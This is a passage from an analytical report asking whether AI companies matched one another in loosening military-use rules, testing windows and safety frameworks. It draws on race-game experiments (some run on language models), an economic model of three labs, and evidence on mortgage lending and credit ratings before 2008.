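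The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, the one who was behind seemed more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this result was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. But among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those further ahead had a higher estimated chance of choosing it again.

### Language models in the same race

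Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same game to seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Over the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17% of the time, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 22%, Claude Opus 5 33%, and Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite 83%, compared with 56% for people.

The opponent's last move best predicted what Claude Sonnet 5 did next, as it did for people. It hardly helped predict GPT-5-nano's choices, which depended more on the distance between the players.

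Unsafe choices didn't rise or fall steadily as competitors were added. In races with three, four and five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano chose it 84%, 87% and 84% of the time. The payoffs also changed with the number of players, so these figures don't isolate the effect of adding competitors.

Language models also may not understand the game well. Pham and colleagues tested a different, smaller model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. The models' choices also depended heavily on the prompt. Among the models tested with different personalities, switching from the most cautious personality to the most risk-loving one raised the rate of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points.

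These games are weak evidence of how AI companies behave, but they are a useful check on the human experiment. Players facing the same rules and payoffs did not all copy their opponents, so matching depends on who is playing and what they have been told to prioritize, as well as on the structure of the race.

### A race between three AI labs

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to estimate how much competition adds to the danger. In its economic model, three labs divide their computing power among making AI more capable, making it safer and serving customers. A faster lab is more likely to win a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys what all three have at stake. Each lab therefore gets the full benefit of its own speed but bears only part of the danger it creates.

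In the starting case, each lab spends 50% of its computing power on capability research and 5% on safety. The labs take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The chance of catastrophe during this transition is 75%.

Gan then raised the safety share to 25% at every lab. The chance of catastrophe fell only to 53.6%, because the labs cancelled part of the benefit by putting all their remaining computing power into capability research, raising its share from 50% to 75%. If the labs instead followed a common research rule that maximised their joint payoff, with the same 25% for safety, the chance was 4.1%.

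Most of that difference comes from going slowly. Even with only 5% for safety, the common rule cuts the chance of catastrophe to about 6% by reducing capability research to 0.06% of computing power, which lengthens the 18 months to 69 months.

One lab slowing down alone reduces the chance of catastrophe only about a quarter as much as the common rule does. If one lab cuts its capability research to 0.06%, its two rivals reduce theirs from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. The rivals' slowdown counts against the argument that they would take advantage of a pause, but it depends on the size of the prize. In Gan's starting case, a very small change of pace by one lab has no effect on the others. With a smaller prize, the rivals would speed up slightly if one lab slowed slightly.

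Labs can therefore be under intense pressure to race even if they don't respond to each small step a rival takes. Likewise, in the prisoner's dilemma, Elm and Oak each wanted to drop the ban regardless of what the other did.

Gan's percentages are not forecasts. The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and reflects that group's judgement. Gan also assumed that racing labs would spend half their computing power on capability research, then adjusted the rewards for speed until they did, so the result can't be evidence that real labs race this hard. In the model, each lab also has to choose one research share and stick to it, revenue from customers doesn't count, and the danger ends once AI surpasses human scientists.

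Coordination still lowers the risk of catastrophe under milder assumptions, but by less. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, the common rule lowers it to 3.8%, a drop of 21 percentage points, compared with 69 in the starting case.

### What the models leave out

In the race models, safety slows a company down. That assumption fits longer testing and promises to pause, which can both delay a release, but not bans on weapons or sexual content. OpenAI could have trained its models just as quickly with "military and warfare" still on its list of forbidden uses. A company with such a ban loses customers, so the example of Elm and Oak describes these bans better than a race does.

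These models also assume that the competitors themselves bear the harm. In the experiment, only a winner could suffer a setback, and Armstrong and colleagues assumed a disaster equally bad for every team. But when a company allows military uses, the people harmed may have no connection with it, in which case it has less reason to hold back than the models imply.

Real buyers also have aims of their own, unlike the prize in a race model, which goes to whichever team is ahead. The Pentagon wanted the same contract term from every AI supplier, and it punished one that refused. A buyer with that much power can persuade several companies to drop a rule even if none of them is reacting to a rival. It can also make rivalry matter more, as Hegseth did when he reminded Amodei that the Pentagon had plenty of other vendors.

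Armstrong's model also leaves out the influence of staff. Each team's capability is fixed, so a team can't lose good researchers by cutting safety. Google employees helped end the company's work on Project Maven, and objections from OpenAI staff contributed to the end of the adult mode. Losing staff over a loosened rule could also slow a company down, reducing or even cancelling what it hoped to gain.

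Reputation is harder to assess. Participants in the experiment were anonymous and played a single short game, so they had no reputation to protect. AI companies need customers to trust them for years. In the example of Elm and Oak, a modest reward for the holdout was enough to keep one ban in place. But customers can only reward or punish a change they know about, so a company that loosens a rule without announcing it may face no penalty until somebody compares the old text with the new one.

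## Were the companies copying one another or responding to the same events?

As far as outsiders can tell, the companies were mostly responding to the same events. The Pentagon's growing demand for AI explains the changes to their military rules better than copying does. The strongest evidence of copying comes from spring 2026, when Google accepted terms much like those xAI and OpenAI had already accepted. Anthropic clearly had competitors in mind when it rewrote its safety framework, but there is little evidence that it was reacting to a rival that had just weakened a promise.

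The table applies the five tests for matching to each episode.

| Episode | Followed a known change by a rival? | Cited rivals? | Competed for the same business? | No shared cause? | Did only competitors loosen? | Case for matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military rules, 2024–25 | Yes, except OpenAI, which moved first | Partly: Google cited global competition but no rival's rule | Partly: all wanted US agencies to use their models, but Meta offers its models as downloads | Fails: Pentagon interest came first | Can't tell: Amazon and Microsoft had no comparable ban to drop | Weak |
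| Classified Pentagon deals, 2026 | Yes: xAI, then OpenAI, then Google | Partly: Google mentioned other suppliers | Yes: one buyer wanted several suppliers | Fails: the Pentagon made the same demand of all | Can't tell: the demand covered every AI supplier | Moderate for Google, weak for OpenAI |
| Testing windows | Unclear: only OpenAI has a well-documented long decline | Partly: unnamed sources did, OpenAI did not | Yes: they sell similar models | Fails: all release models more often | Can't tell: too few published figures | Very weak |
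| Competitor clauses | Yes: Anthropic, then OpenAI | Partly: both clauses concern rivals' safeguards, not rivals' clauses | Weakly: the clause itself wins no customers | Fails: METR had already published the idea | Can't tell: no suitable comparison | Weak to moderate |
| Anthropic's pause promise, 2026 | Partly: OpenAI had relaxed its release rule ten months earlier | Yes, but Anthropic was anticipating a problem | Yes: a pause could cost it customers | Fails: regulation was weak for everyone | Can't tell: no suitable comparison | Weak |

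None of the episodes rules out shared causes or allows a proper comparison with unexposed companies, so the order of events can't show whether the companies were copying one another or responding to the same events.

### The Pentagon's part

The Pentagon was interested in generative AI before any of the four companies changed its military rules. It set up a task force on the technology in August 2023, five months before OpenAI deleted "military and warfare" from its policy, according to The Information. The large contracts didn't come until July 2025, so in 2024 the companies were acting on business they expected.

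In a January 2026 memo, Hegseth gave Pentagon officials 180 days to add "any lawful use" language to AI contracts (Department of War, 2026). He also required models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications".

But the Pentagon also used the companies' rivalry to get what it wanted. Emil Michael, its negotiator, said he had contacted OpenAI after realising how much the military depended on Claude. *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’* (Ma, 2026) reports that he wanted to give every supplier "the same exact terms" so that he would have alternatives. A source told Axios that the fight with Anthropic was a useful way to set the tone for talks with the other three companies.

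In an open letter quoted in Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026), employees of Google and OpenAI wrote that the Pentagon was trying to "divide each company with fear that the other will give in". They added that the tactic could work only if the companies did not know where the others stood. Elm and Oak are in the same position when neither would gain by dropping its ban alone, because each keeps its ban only while it expects the other to do so.

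### Other shared causes

The change of administration in January 2025 can't explain most of the military changes. OpenAI and Anthropic had loosened their rules months before the election, and Meta announced its exemption the day before the vote. Only Google changed its rules afterwards, two weeks into Trump's term. Fortune noted that Trump had by then rescinded an order by President Biden that required companies to share some safety test results with the government. Rescinding it may have made it easier for companies to weaken their safety frameworks, and Anthropic cited an "anti-regulatory political climate" when it rewrote its own in 2026.

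DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its powerful R1 model on the day of Trump's inauguration, so the dates can't show whether Google was responding to the new administration or to Chinese competition. Demis Hassabis gave some support to the second explanation in Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025), saying that there were now "tons of models available", including Chinese and open-source ones, and that much of the technology was "commoditized". Meta had also cited competition with China, two months before R1 came out, so the wider rivalry with China explains more than DeepSeek does.

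The influence of the war in Ukraine is harder to assess. The war had been going on for almost two years when OpenAI changed its policy, so it doesn't explain why the companies dropped their bans when they did. It probably increased interest in drones and defences against them, which could help explain OpenAI's partnership with Anduril. Google did not mention Ukraine in the blog post announcing its new principles.

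Employees also lost some of their power to object, especially at Google. The company fired dozens of workers who protested against an Israeli military contract in early 2024 (Fortune, *Google's AI views evolve in an increasingly complex geopolitical landscape*, 2025). In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026), a former employee said that layoffs had weakened workers and that Google had closed many internal mailing lists after Project Maven. Thousands signed the 2018 petition against Maven, while about a thousand signed the 2026 letter.

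This helps explain how Google could drop its ban, but not why it wanted to. Employees also still had some influence. The backlash against OpenAI's Pentagon deal included objections from its own staff, and OpenAI amended the deal within days. Several Google employees publicly said they had resigned over the company's agreement, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026).

Some of the old rules were hard to apply. According to NBC San Diego, OpenAI's Anna Makanju said many people had read the company's "blanket prohibition on military" as ruling out uses that it supported. Anthropic found that its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a capability threshold. These problems are good reasons to rewrite a rule, but they don't explain why the new rule should be looser. OpenAI could have kept its ban and added an exception for cybersecurity, and Anthropic could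 have promised to pause whenever its tests were inconclusive.

### Why a company might hide or exaggerate rivalry

The companies gave different reasons for similar changes. OpenAI cited clarity in 2024, while Google and Meta cited national security and democracy. In 2026, Anthropic explicitly cited competition.

A company has good reasons to understate rivalry. If it admits that it dropped a weapons ban because a competitor was winning contracts, it more or less concedes that it still thought the ban was right and gave it up for money. That would be awkward to explain to employees who joined partly because of the ban. The next large customer would also learn that the company will drop a restriction if a rival does.

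A company can also benefit from exaggerating rivalry, because a decision looks more excusable if competitors forced it. Anthropic may be sincere when it stresses competition, but it has a further reason to do so, because the argument supports its lobbying for regulation that would bind every leading developer.

Google's account is especially hard to interpret. Hassabis told Axios that Google's values and intent had not changed. Alex Turner, a research scientist who tried to stop Google's 2026 Pentagon deal and later left, disagrees. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, published as turntrout, he points out that Hassabis co-wrote the post announcing the new principles, which no longer prohibited weapons. Hassabis could reply that the same values led to a different rule because circumstances had changed. His remark about commoditised models suggests this argument, since a ban at Google does less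 to keep AI away from armies once they can get it elsewhere.

Hassabis's argument depends on what other suppliers do, so it is the closest Google came to saying it was matching its competitors. But he was talking about how many models were available, and he didn't say that Google was responding to OpenAI's or Meta's new rules.

Private messages can differ sharply from public statements. Michael privately told Amodei that a deal was close, then announced the next day that there was no active negotiation, according to Axios' *How Anthropic's Pentagon deal could get revived* (2026). Michael speaks for the buyer, not for an AI company, but the companies' public explanations also deserve caution.

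### Companies that don't fit a simple pattern

Google kept its pledge for more than six years even though Amazon and Microsoft sold cloud services to the Pentagon without a similar ban. If their lack of a ban had been enough to make Google drop its own, Google should have done so much earlier. However, the ban probably cost Google more business once the Pentagon wanted generative AI as well as cloud storage. Google may also have been catching up with Amazon and Microsoft, in which case it was responding to rivals that hadn't loosened any restrictions.

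OpenAI changed its rule before the other three companies, so it can't have been matching them. But Microsoft, a close partner in the defence business, had invested $13 billion in OpenAI and was reselling its software, according to The Intercept. This supports the explanation based on demand, since OpenAI could see a military market through Microsoft even if no rival lab had entered it.

Anthropic's refusal in 2026 is weak evidence of whether the Pentagon or the example of competitors had more influence on the companies that agreed, because both encouraged them to agree.

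OpenAI reached its deal within hours of Anthropic's break with the Pentagon. Anthropic had just refused to loosen its rules, so OpenAI was taking business its rival had turned down, not copying a rival's concession. Just Security's *Big Tech's Moment of Truth on AI Safety* had predicted that companies would be tempted to do this and urged them to refuse together. It also noted reports that xAI had signed an agreement without restrictions earlier that week. OpenAI may have felt pressure from that deal, but it negotiated its own limits instead of copying xAI's reported terms.

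Google's choices were also mixed. In February 2026 it left a $100 million Pentagon contest to build drone swarms after an internal ethics review, The Next Web reported. Axios reported that xAI was bidding for autonomous drone software and OpenAI was seeking a limited role, so Google would have had more reason to stay if it had simply been matching its competitors. But in April it agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose".

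### How strong the case is in each episode

The evidence that companies were matching one another when they changed their military rules in 2024 and 2025 is weak, though somewhat stronger for Google than for Anthropic or Meta. Google moved last, after three other AI developers had made allowances for US agencies, and Hassabis cited the supply of other models. The case would be much stronger if internal messages from the months before February 2025 showed Google's executives discussing Meta's exemption or contracts they were losing to OpenAI. OpenAI's messages with Microsoft and DARPA from late 2023 would show whether potential military customers prompted the first change.

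The evidence that Google was copying other companies when it made its 2026 deal is moderate. When it signed, Google said it was proud to be part of "a broad consortium" of AI labs and cloud companies, according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026). Nolan noted that Google could defend itself by pointing to the other companies that had agreed. But the Pentagon had just punished Anthropic for refusing, and fear of the same treatment would explain Google's decision about as well.

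Google's terms also seem weaker than OpenAI's. Google had to adjust its safety filters at the government's request. Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher at the institute LawAI, told Nolan that Google also had no contractual guarantee against mass surveillance like the one OpenAI appeared to have, but he cautioned that OpenAI had published only part of its contract. If the comparison is right, Google conceded more than OpenAI did, possibly because it had less bargaining power by April, when the Pentagon already had two replacements for Claude.

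The drafts of Google's contract would help most in determining whether the companies copied one another. If Google first asked for the same limits as OpenAI and dropped them after learning what xAI had accepted, that would be strong evidence of matching. Biddle reported that The Intercept had not yet received Google's contract in September 2026, and that the government had blacked out the whole "System Oversight" section of OpenAI's.

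The evidence that companies matched one another's shorter testing windows is very weak. OpenAI's testers blamed competition for their shorter deadlines, which is evidence of a race, but nobody has shown that OpenAI cut its testing time because a rival had. The Pentagon has since given companies another reason to hurry, with a memo from Hegseth that made it a "primary procurement criterion" that the military get new models within 30 days of their public release. But most of the known short windows came before the memo, and the 30 days start only after the public release. To show matching, outsiders would need release schedules and records of when testers got access. The strongest evidence would be a launch that a company moved to an earlier date because of a rival's announcement, leaving its testers with less time.

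The case that OpenAI copied its competitor clause from Anthropic is weak to moderate, because OpenAI knew Anthropic's policy but could have taken the idea from METR. Drafts of OpenAI's framework might show where the wording came from. Even so, copying would not prove that OpenAI adopted the clause because it feared losing business to Anthropic.

Competition was clearly one reason Anthropic dropped its pause promise. Mowshowitz thought blaming competitive pressure left a lot out but was not wrong. The case that Anthropic was matching its rivals is still weak, because it was worried about what they would do during a future pause and did not point to a promise they had already broken. Evidence in board papers that OpenAI's 2025 revision influenced the decision could change that conclusion.

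Lawsuits are the most likely way for such records to become public. Anthropic's cases against the government produced the emails between Amodei and Michael, but they are less likely to reveal internal discussions at Google or OpenAI. Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman revealed that in October 2022 Altman told OpenAI's board he wanted to release a small language model that people could run on their own computers "before Stability or someone else does", referring to Stability AI. He thought this would discourage others from releasing similarly powerful models, according to Internal Tech Emails' *Anthropic and Dario Amodei* (2026). The email was about a product release rather than a safety rule, but a similar message about a usage policy or a testing deadline would be better evidence that the companies match one another than anything now public.

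## What does the loosening of mortgage lending before 2008 show about competition and standards?

Economists know far more about how competition affected mortgage lenders than anyone knows about how it affects AI companies. A 1975 law requires most US mortgage lenders in metropolitan areas to publish data on the applications they receive, and thousands of lenders were competing in hundreds of cities before the 2008 financial crisis. Economists can therefore compare cities where many new lenders arrived with cities where few did, but there are too few AI companies for a similar comparison.

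The mortgage evidence supports the idea that competition can lower standards, but the effect was modest and mostly limited to riskier borrowers. A widespread belief that house prices would keep rising may explain more of the loosening.

### How US lenders relaxed their checks

Before granting a mortgage, a careful lender checks the applicant's income and credit history and asks for a deposit. If the borrower stops paying, the lender can sell the house, and the deposit partly protects the lender if the house has lost value.

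Between 2002 and 2006, US lenders made many more loans without some of these safeguards. *Why Did So Many People Make So Many Ex Post Bad Decisions?* (Foote, Gerardi and Willen, 2012) describes rapid growth in loans with little or no proof of income, loans with no deposit, and loans to people with a history of serious debt problems. Many of these were subprime loans, which cost more and went to borrowers with poor or short credit histories. Subprime loans grew from 9% of new mortgage lending in 2000 to 20% in 2006, according to *Credit Booms and Lending Standards* (Dell'Ariccia, Igan and Laeven, 2009).

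Lenders sold most of these loans to investors. *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?* (Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2008) reports that the share of subprime lending packaged into securities rose from under 30% in 1995 to over 80% in 2006. An investment bank typically pooled about 2,000 loans and sold investors the right to the borrowers' payments. It divided the pool into slices, and investors in the lowest-rated slices took the first losses. If those slices made up 20% of the pool and each repossessed house recovered half its loan, 40% of borrowers could lose their homes before investors in the top-rated slice lost anything.

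By then the original lender had been repaid, so most of the loss fell on whoever held the securities. The lender still carried some risk, because contracts often required it to buy back loans that defaulted soon after the sale.

Banks also pooled the lower-rated slices of many deals into new securities, called collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), and sliced those up in the same way. Foote and colleagues found that investors lost money on fewer than 10% of the top-rated mortgage securities issued in 2006, but on about 90% of the top-rated CDO slices.

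### Lenders turned down fewer people where new rivals arrived

Dell'Ariccia and colleagues used more than 50 million loan applications from 2000 to 2006 to measure how often lenders turned people down in 379 metropolitan areas. They followed each area over time and controlled for nationwide changes in each year, as well as local incomes, unemployment and house prices.

Incumbents, the lenders already active in an area at the start of the year, had a denial rate about 1.5 percentage points lower where newcomers' share of subprime applications was 10 points higher. This is a fairly small difference, since subprime lenders normally turned down about half of their applicants.

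The table compares this effect with other influences on denial rates. "Much" here means one standard deviation, a common measure of how widely figures vary.

| Difference | Change in subprime denial rate | Change in prime denial rate |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomers' share 10 points higher (incumbents only) | 1.5 points lower | 0.2 points lower, on weak evidence |
| Much larger number of competing lenders | 3 points lower | No clear change |
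| Much larger number of applications | 4 points lower | 3 points higher, but no clear change after adjusting for who applied |
| Much faster growth in house prices | 2 points lower | 1 point lower |

Dell'Ariccia and colleagues concluded that newcomers had "forced" incumbent local lenders to cut their standards. Newcomers paid 2.7% interest on their liabilities, while incumbents paid 2.9%, so incumbents had trouble competing on price.

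This is better evidence of matching than any of the AI episodes, because national causes such as low interest rates can't explain why incumbents loosened more in some cities than in others. But newcomers did not choose cities at random. They may have gone where they expected lending to grow, and incumbents there may have loosened for the same reason. Incumbents' earlier denial rates were almost unrelated to later entry, but this rules out only some explanations of this kind. The abstract of the published version, *Credit booms and lending standards* (2012), emphasises growing demand for loans and does not mention newcomers, so the finding about entry deserves less weight than the one about demand.

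The study measured how incumbents changed their denial rates. It did not estimate how much business they would have lost by keeping those rates unchanged, so it has no figure comparable to Anthropic's estimates of what refusing might cost the company.

### Why checks can stop paying in a boom

In 2006, Giovanni Dell'Ariccia and Robert Marquez proposed a theory of why lenders stop checking applicants when demand rises. Each bank knows its own past customers but can't tell whether a stranger is new to the market or has already failed another bank's checks. It checks strangers mainly to avoid lending to other banks' rejects. In a boom, so many strangers are new to the market that the checks may cost more than they save.

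Suppose 100 strangers apply to a bank in a quiet year. Other banks have rejected 40 of them, all of whom would default. The other 60 are new to the market, and 6 of them would default. Each default costs the bank 20 and each check costs 5. Lending to everyone without checking would cost the bank 920 (46 defaults), while checking everyone costs 500, so the bank checks.

In a boom, the same 40 rejected applicants apply along with 360 newcomers, of whom 36 would default. Lending to everyone now costs 1,520, while checking everyone costs 2,000, so the bank stops checking and defaults rise from none to 76.

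The banks in this example are all reacting to the same boom, not copying one another. But a bank can also stop checking because the others have. If the other banks stop checking in the quiet year, they lend to the 40 applicants they would otherwise reject, and only the 60 newcomers apply to our bank. Their defaults would cost it 120 and checks would cost 300, so it stops checking too, even without a boom. The banks can therefore end up all checking or all not checking, just as Elm and Oak can both keep their bans or both drop them when a company gains nothing by dropping its ban alone.

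In Dell'Ariccia and Marquez's theory, ending the checks in a boom is best for banks and borrowers taken together, because many good borrowers get loans without the expense of screening. It also leaves the banks with worse loans and makes a crisis more likely. A drop in standards therefore doesn't prove that the lenders were foolish, even if it harms the wider economy.

### Did selling loans make lenders careless?

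A lender that expects to sell a loan has less reason to find out whether the borrower can repay it. This is hard to test, because the loans that lenders sell may differ from the ones they keep. Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues tried to solve this problem by using a quirk in how the industry treated credit scores.

The most common US credit score, FICO, ranks people by how likely they are to miss payments, and nearly everyone scores between 500 and 800. In the 1990s Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages, released research linking about half of defaults to scores below 620, according to The New Republic's *Maybe Securitization Didn't Cause the Crisis*. Their guidelines warned against lending below that score. Keys and colleagues argued that private investors adopted 620 as a rule of thumb, which made a loan to someone scoring 621 easier to sell than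 one to someone scoring 619. These two borrowers are almost equally risky, so if loans just above 620 default more often than loans just below it, lenders probably checked the higher-scoring borrowers less carefully.

One study examined more than a million home loans from 2001 to 2006. Among loans with little proof of income, investors held more than twice as many with credit scores just above 620 as just below it. The loans just above 620 should have been very slightly safer, but they defaulted more often within two years. The difference was 10% to 25% of the average default rate of 5%, or roughly 0.5 to 1.25 percentage points.

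Loans with full paperwork had a similar cutoff at 600, and again investors held about twice as many loans above it, but there was no significant gap in defaults. Keys and colleagues concluded that lenders had neglected the checks that investors couldn't see, such as whether a borrower's income was likely to last; full paperwork left lenders less to neglect.

Bubb and Kaufman, in *Securitization and Moral Hazard*, explained the cutoff differently. In their account, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac told lenders to examine applicants below 620 more closely, and lenders did so whether or not they planned to sell the loan. The extra scrutiny would reduce defaults just below the line even if selling loans had no effect.

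The main data Keys and colleagues used covered only loans that lenders had sold, so it could not show that the chance of a sale jumped at a credit score of 620. Bubb and Kaufman, whose data also included loans that lenders kept, found that the number of loans and the default rate both jumped at 620 but the share of loans sold did not. Lenders also continued to use the cutoffs in 2008 and 2009, after the market for private mortgage securities had shut down.

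The two sides never agreed. In *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization* (2012), Keys, Seru and Vig extended the analysis to loans that banks had kept and still found that selling loans affected how lenders checked subprime borrowers with little paperwork. Bubb and Kaufman maintained in the published version of their paper, *Securitization and moral hazard* (2014), that the cutoffs could not be used to measure this effect. Their objection seriously weakens the original test, but it doesn't show that selling loans was harmless. Using a different method, Dell'Ariccia and colleagues found lower subprime denial rates where lenders sold more of their loans.

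### Credit ratings got worse as a third agency grew

Investors who couldn't check thousands of loans themselves relied partly on rating agencies, which grade the risk that a borrower or security will default. The company that issues a bond usually pays for its rating and wants a high one. Competition Policy International's *Looking at Credit Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens* quotes the remark that ratings quality has "surprisingly few friends", since investors also dislike downgrades of securities they own.

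Moody's and Standard & Poor's dominated credit rating until a third agency, Fitch, expanded. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, studied how Fitch's growth affected corporate bond ratings. Fitch's share of ratings in the median industry rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third by 2007, but Fitch grew much faster in some industries than in others. They could therefore compare industries while allowing for trends that affected all of them.

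As Fitch gained share in an industry, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and those ratings became worse at predicting bond yields and defaults. In one version of the analysis, when Fitch's share was low, companies that Standard & Poor's rated as risky were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated as safe. When Fitch's share was high, they were only 2.2 times as likely.

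Becker and Milbourn suggest that reputation normally keeps rating agencies honest, because an accurate agency can expect profitable business for years. Competition reduces those future profits, so an agency has less to lose by damaging its reputation. Defaults are rare and may come years after a rating, so leniency can also go unnoticed for a long time.

Becker and Milbourn found little sign that Fitch had grown fastest in industries that were becoming harder to rate, since accounting figures predicted defaults just as well where Fitch was strong. The effect of competition seems to depend on who the competitor is. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, a study of government debt from 2000 to 2016, found that Moody's and Standard & Poor's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share but lower ones after a smaller agency, DBRS, did. Pressure from regulators weakened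 any tendency to inflate ratings.

### "You've got to get up and dance"

In July 2007 Chuck Prince, the chief executive of Citigroup, told the Financial Times that things would get complicated when the music stopped, but until then "you've got to get up and dance" (quoted in Barry Popik's *We have to dance until the music stops*). This became the best-known description of competitive pressure before the crisis. Prince was talking about loans for corporate buyouts, though people often apply the remark to mortgages.

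Prince defended the remark in 2010 before the commission Congress had set up to investigate the crisis. According to Naked Capitalism's *Citigroup's Chuck Prince confirms that risky behavior drives out prudent* (2010), he feared Citigroup would lose market share and staff if it pulled back alone, and he said he had asked regulators to step in. Anthropic made a similar argument when it dropped its pause promise and called for rules that would bind every leading developer.

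Prince explained Citigroup's mortgage losses quite differently. In an interview with the staff of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, published as *Charles Prince* (2010), he discussed $40 billion of top-rated mortgage securities that the bank had kept. He said "no one thought that these were risky", and that his head of bond trading was still assuring him in October 2007 that the bank would never lose a penny on them. He did not say that rivals had forced Citigroup to hold them. By his own account, he went along with the buyout loans despite seeing the danger, but did not see the danger in the mortgage securities.

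### Mistaken beliefs about house prices

Foote and colleagues think mistaken beliefs about house prices explain most of the mortgage crisis. A lender that expects prices to keep rising has little reason to check a borrower's income, because it can recover its money by selling the house if the borrower defaults. The same expectation gives borrowers a reason to buy the largest house they can and investors a reason to fund the loans.

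Investors had plenty of information. Lenders labelled each loan to show whether they had checked the borrower's income and savings, and investors received monthly data on every loan in a pool. In August 2005 analysts at the investment bank Lehman Brothers estimated that a pool of subprime loans would lose 17.1% of its value if house prices fell by 5% a year. They called this scenario "meltdown" and gave it a 5% chance. By 2012 the forecast loss on similar loans was about 22%. The analysts understood the effect of falling prices fairly well but thought such a fall was very unlikely.

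The pattern of losses also counts against the idea that insiders knowingly passed bad loans to outsiders. Six of the ten institutions with the largest losses by June 2008, including Citigroup and Merrill Lynch, owned companies that made subprime loans. Executives at Bear Stearns had put their own money into its failing mortgage funds. One of the biggest winners was John Paulson, a hedge fund manager with no background in mortgages, who made $15 billion by betting that house prices would fall.

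Competition was not new either. Foote and colleagues quote a journalist who complained in 1990 that "competitive pressures" were leading lenders to approve loans with little paperwork and small down payments. Fannie Mae reported that year that 30% to 35% of the loans it insured had little or no documentation. Lenders had also been selling mortgages to investors for decades.

These facts make it hard to believe that most bankers saw the crash coming, but they don't show that incentives were sound. A bank can lose heavily on business that its managers had good reason to pursue at the time. A bankruptcy examiner quoted in the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Final Report, Chapter 9* said that New Century, a large subprime lender, had a "brazen obsession" with making more loans. As investors asked the company to buy back more and more bad loans, one of its executives cut the budget of an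 audit group that he thought was interfering in the business. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short reply to Foote and colleagues, adds that regulators are not excused just because many investors made the same mistake as borrowers.

Optimism about house prices can explain why standards fell across the country, and competition can explain why they fell further in some cities. Dell'Ariccia and colleagues controlled for local house prices and still found that newcomers had an effect. The economist John Taylor mainly blamed another national cause, the Federal Reserve's decision to keep interest rates too low for too long, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Final Report, Chapter 7*.

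### How well the comparison with AI holds

Mortgage lenders passed much of their risk to investors who had agreed to take it and had data on what they were buying. AI companies mostly don't sell their risk, but their models can hurt people who never agreed to bear it, such as civilians near a badly chosen military target. An AI company has even less reason to be careful about this kind of harm than a lender had to be careful about loans it sold.

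The race models assume that a catastrophe would destroy the company along with everyone else, which gives the company more reason to fear it. But Citigroup and Bear Stearns also stood to lose a great deal, and this did not save them because they thought the danger was remote. If Foote and colleagues are right, making AI companies pay for the damage they cause would do little to prevent a disaster that their executives believe is impossible.

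Mortgage losses took a long time to appear. While house prices were rising, a borrower who couldn't keep up with payments could sell or refinance, so weak checks did little visible harm. Well under 10% of the no-deposit loans made before 2006 were seriously overdue after two years. AI companies could be falsely reassured in the same way by a run of releases without an accident, since a danger that a short test missed may cause no trouble until someone exploits it. Some AI harms become obvious much sooner, though, such as Grok's images of real people.

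A typical metropolitan area had around 200 mortgage lenders, so no lender could protect the market by keeping its own standards tight. Only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models, which makes the rating agencies a closer comparison. Becker and Milbourn's results suggest that standards can slip even when just three firms dominate a market. But a few AI companies can watch one another and negotiate common limits far more easily than hundreds of lenders could.

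The comparison between mortgage lending and AI is weakest on measurement. Economists could count how many applicants a lender turned down and how many borrowers later defaulted. AI has no equivalent of a default rate, and companies often don't make clear which commitments they have weakened. If lenders lowered their standards despite clear records, AI companies may find it easier to do so unnoticed, but outsiders will also struggle to prove that they have. If the findings of Keys and colleagues survive Bubb and Kaufman's objection, lenders kept to the credit score that investors could see and neglected the checks that investors couldn't see. An AI company might similarly keep its published safety framework intact while giving testers less time.

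In both OpenAI's competitor clause and the theory of lending booms, the first firm to loosen makes loosening look less harmful for the next. In the example above, a bank can safely stop checking borrowers once its rivals have lent to the worst ones. The clause likewise allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards once a rival has released a similarly dangerous model. But while the bank avoids the losses from bad borrowers who went to its rivals, a second unguarded AI model can still add to the danger the first one created.

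The US government began deliberately lowering mortgage standards in 1944, when it started guaranteeing loans to returning soldiers. By the late 1960s the average deposit on those loans was about 2%. More of these borrowers fell behind on their payments, but people generally considered the programme a success because it helped many of them buy homes. Foote and colleagues found no comparable government push in the years before the crisis.

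A powerful buyer can raise or lower standards across an industry, depending on what it wants. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac made lenders more careful by buying so many mortgages that their credit-score rules spread throughout the industry. Bubb and Kaufman concluded that large buyers could, to some extent, regulate how lenders check borrowers. Private mortgage investors, however, knowingly bought loans with little paperwork. The Pentagon has power over AI suppliers similar to Fannie and Freddie's power over lenders, but used it to demand fewer restrictions.

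## Do loosened rules spread faster than tightened ones?

Loosened rules did not spread faster than tightened ones in the few cases that outsiders can date. Safety frameworks reached a third leading company eight months after Anthropic published the first one, while relaxed military rules reached a third ten months after OpenAI's edit. There are far too few cases to settle the question, though, and companies adopted the less demanding parts of each other's safety practices much more readily than the more demanding parts.

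### The race-to-the-top argument

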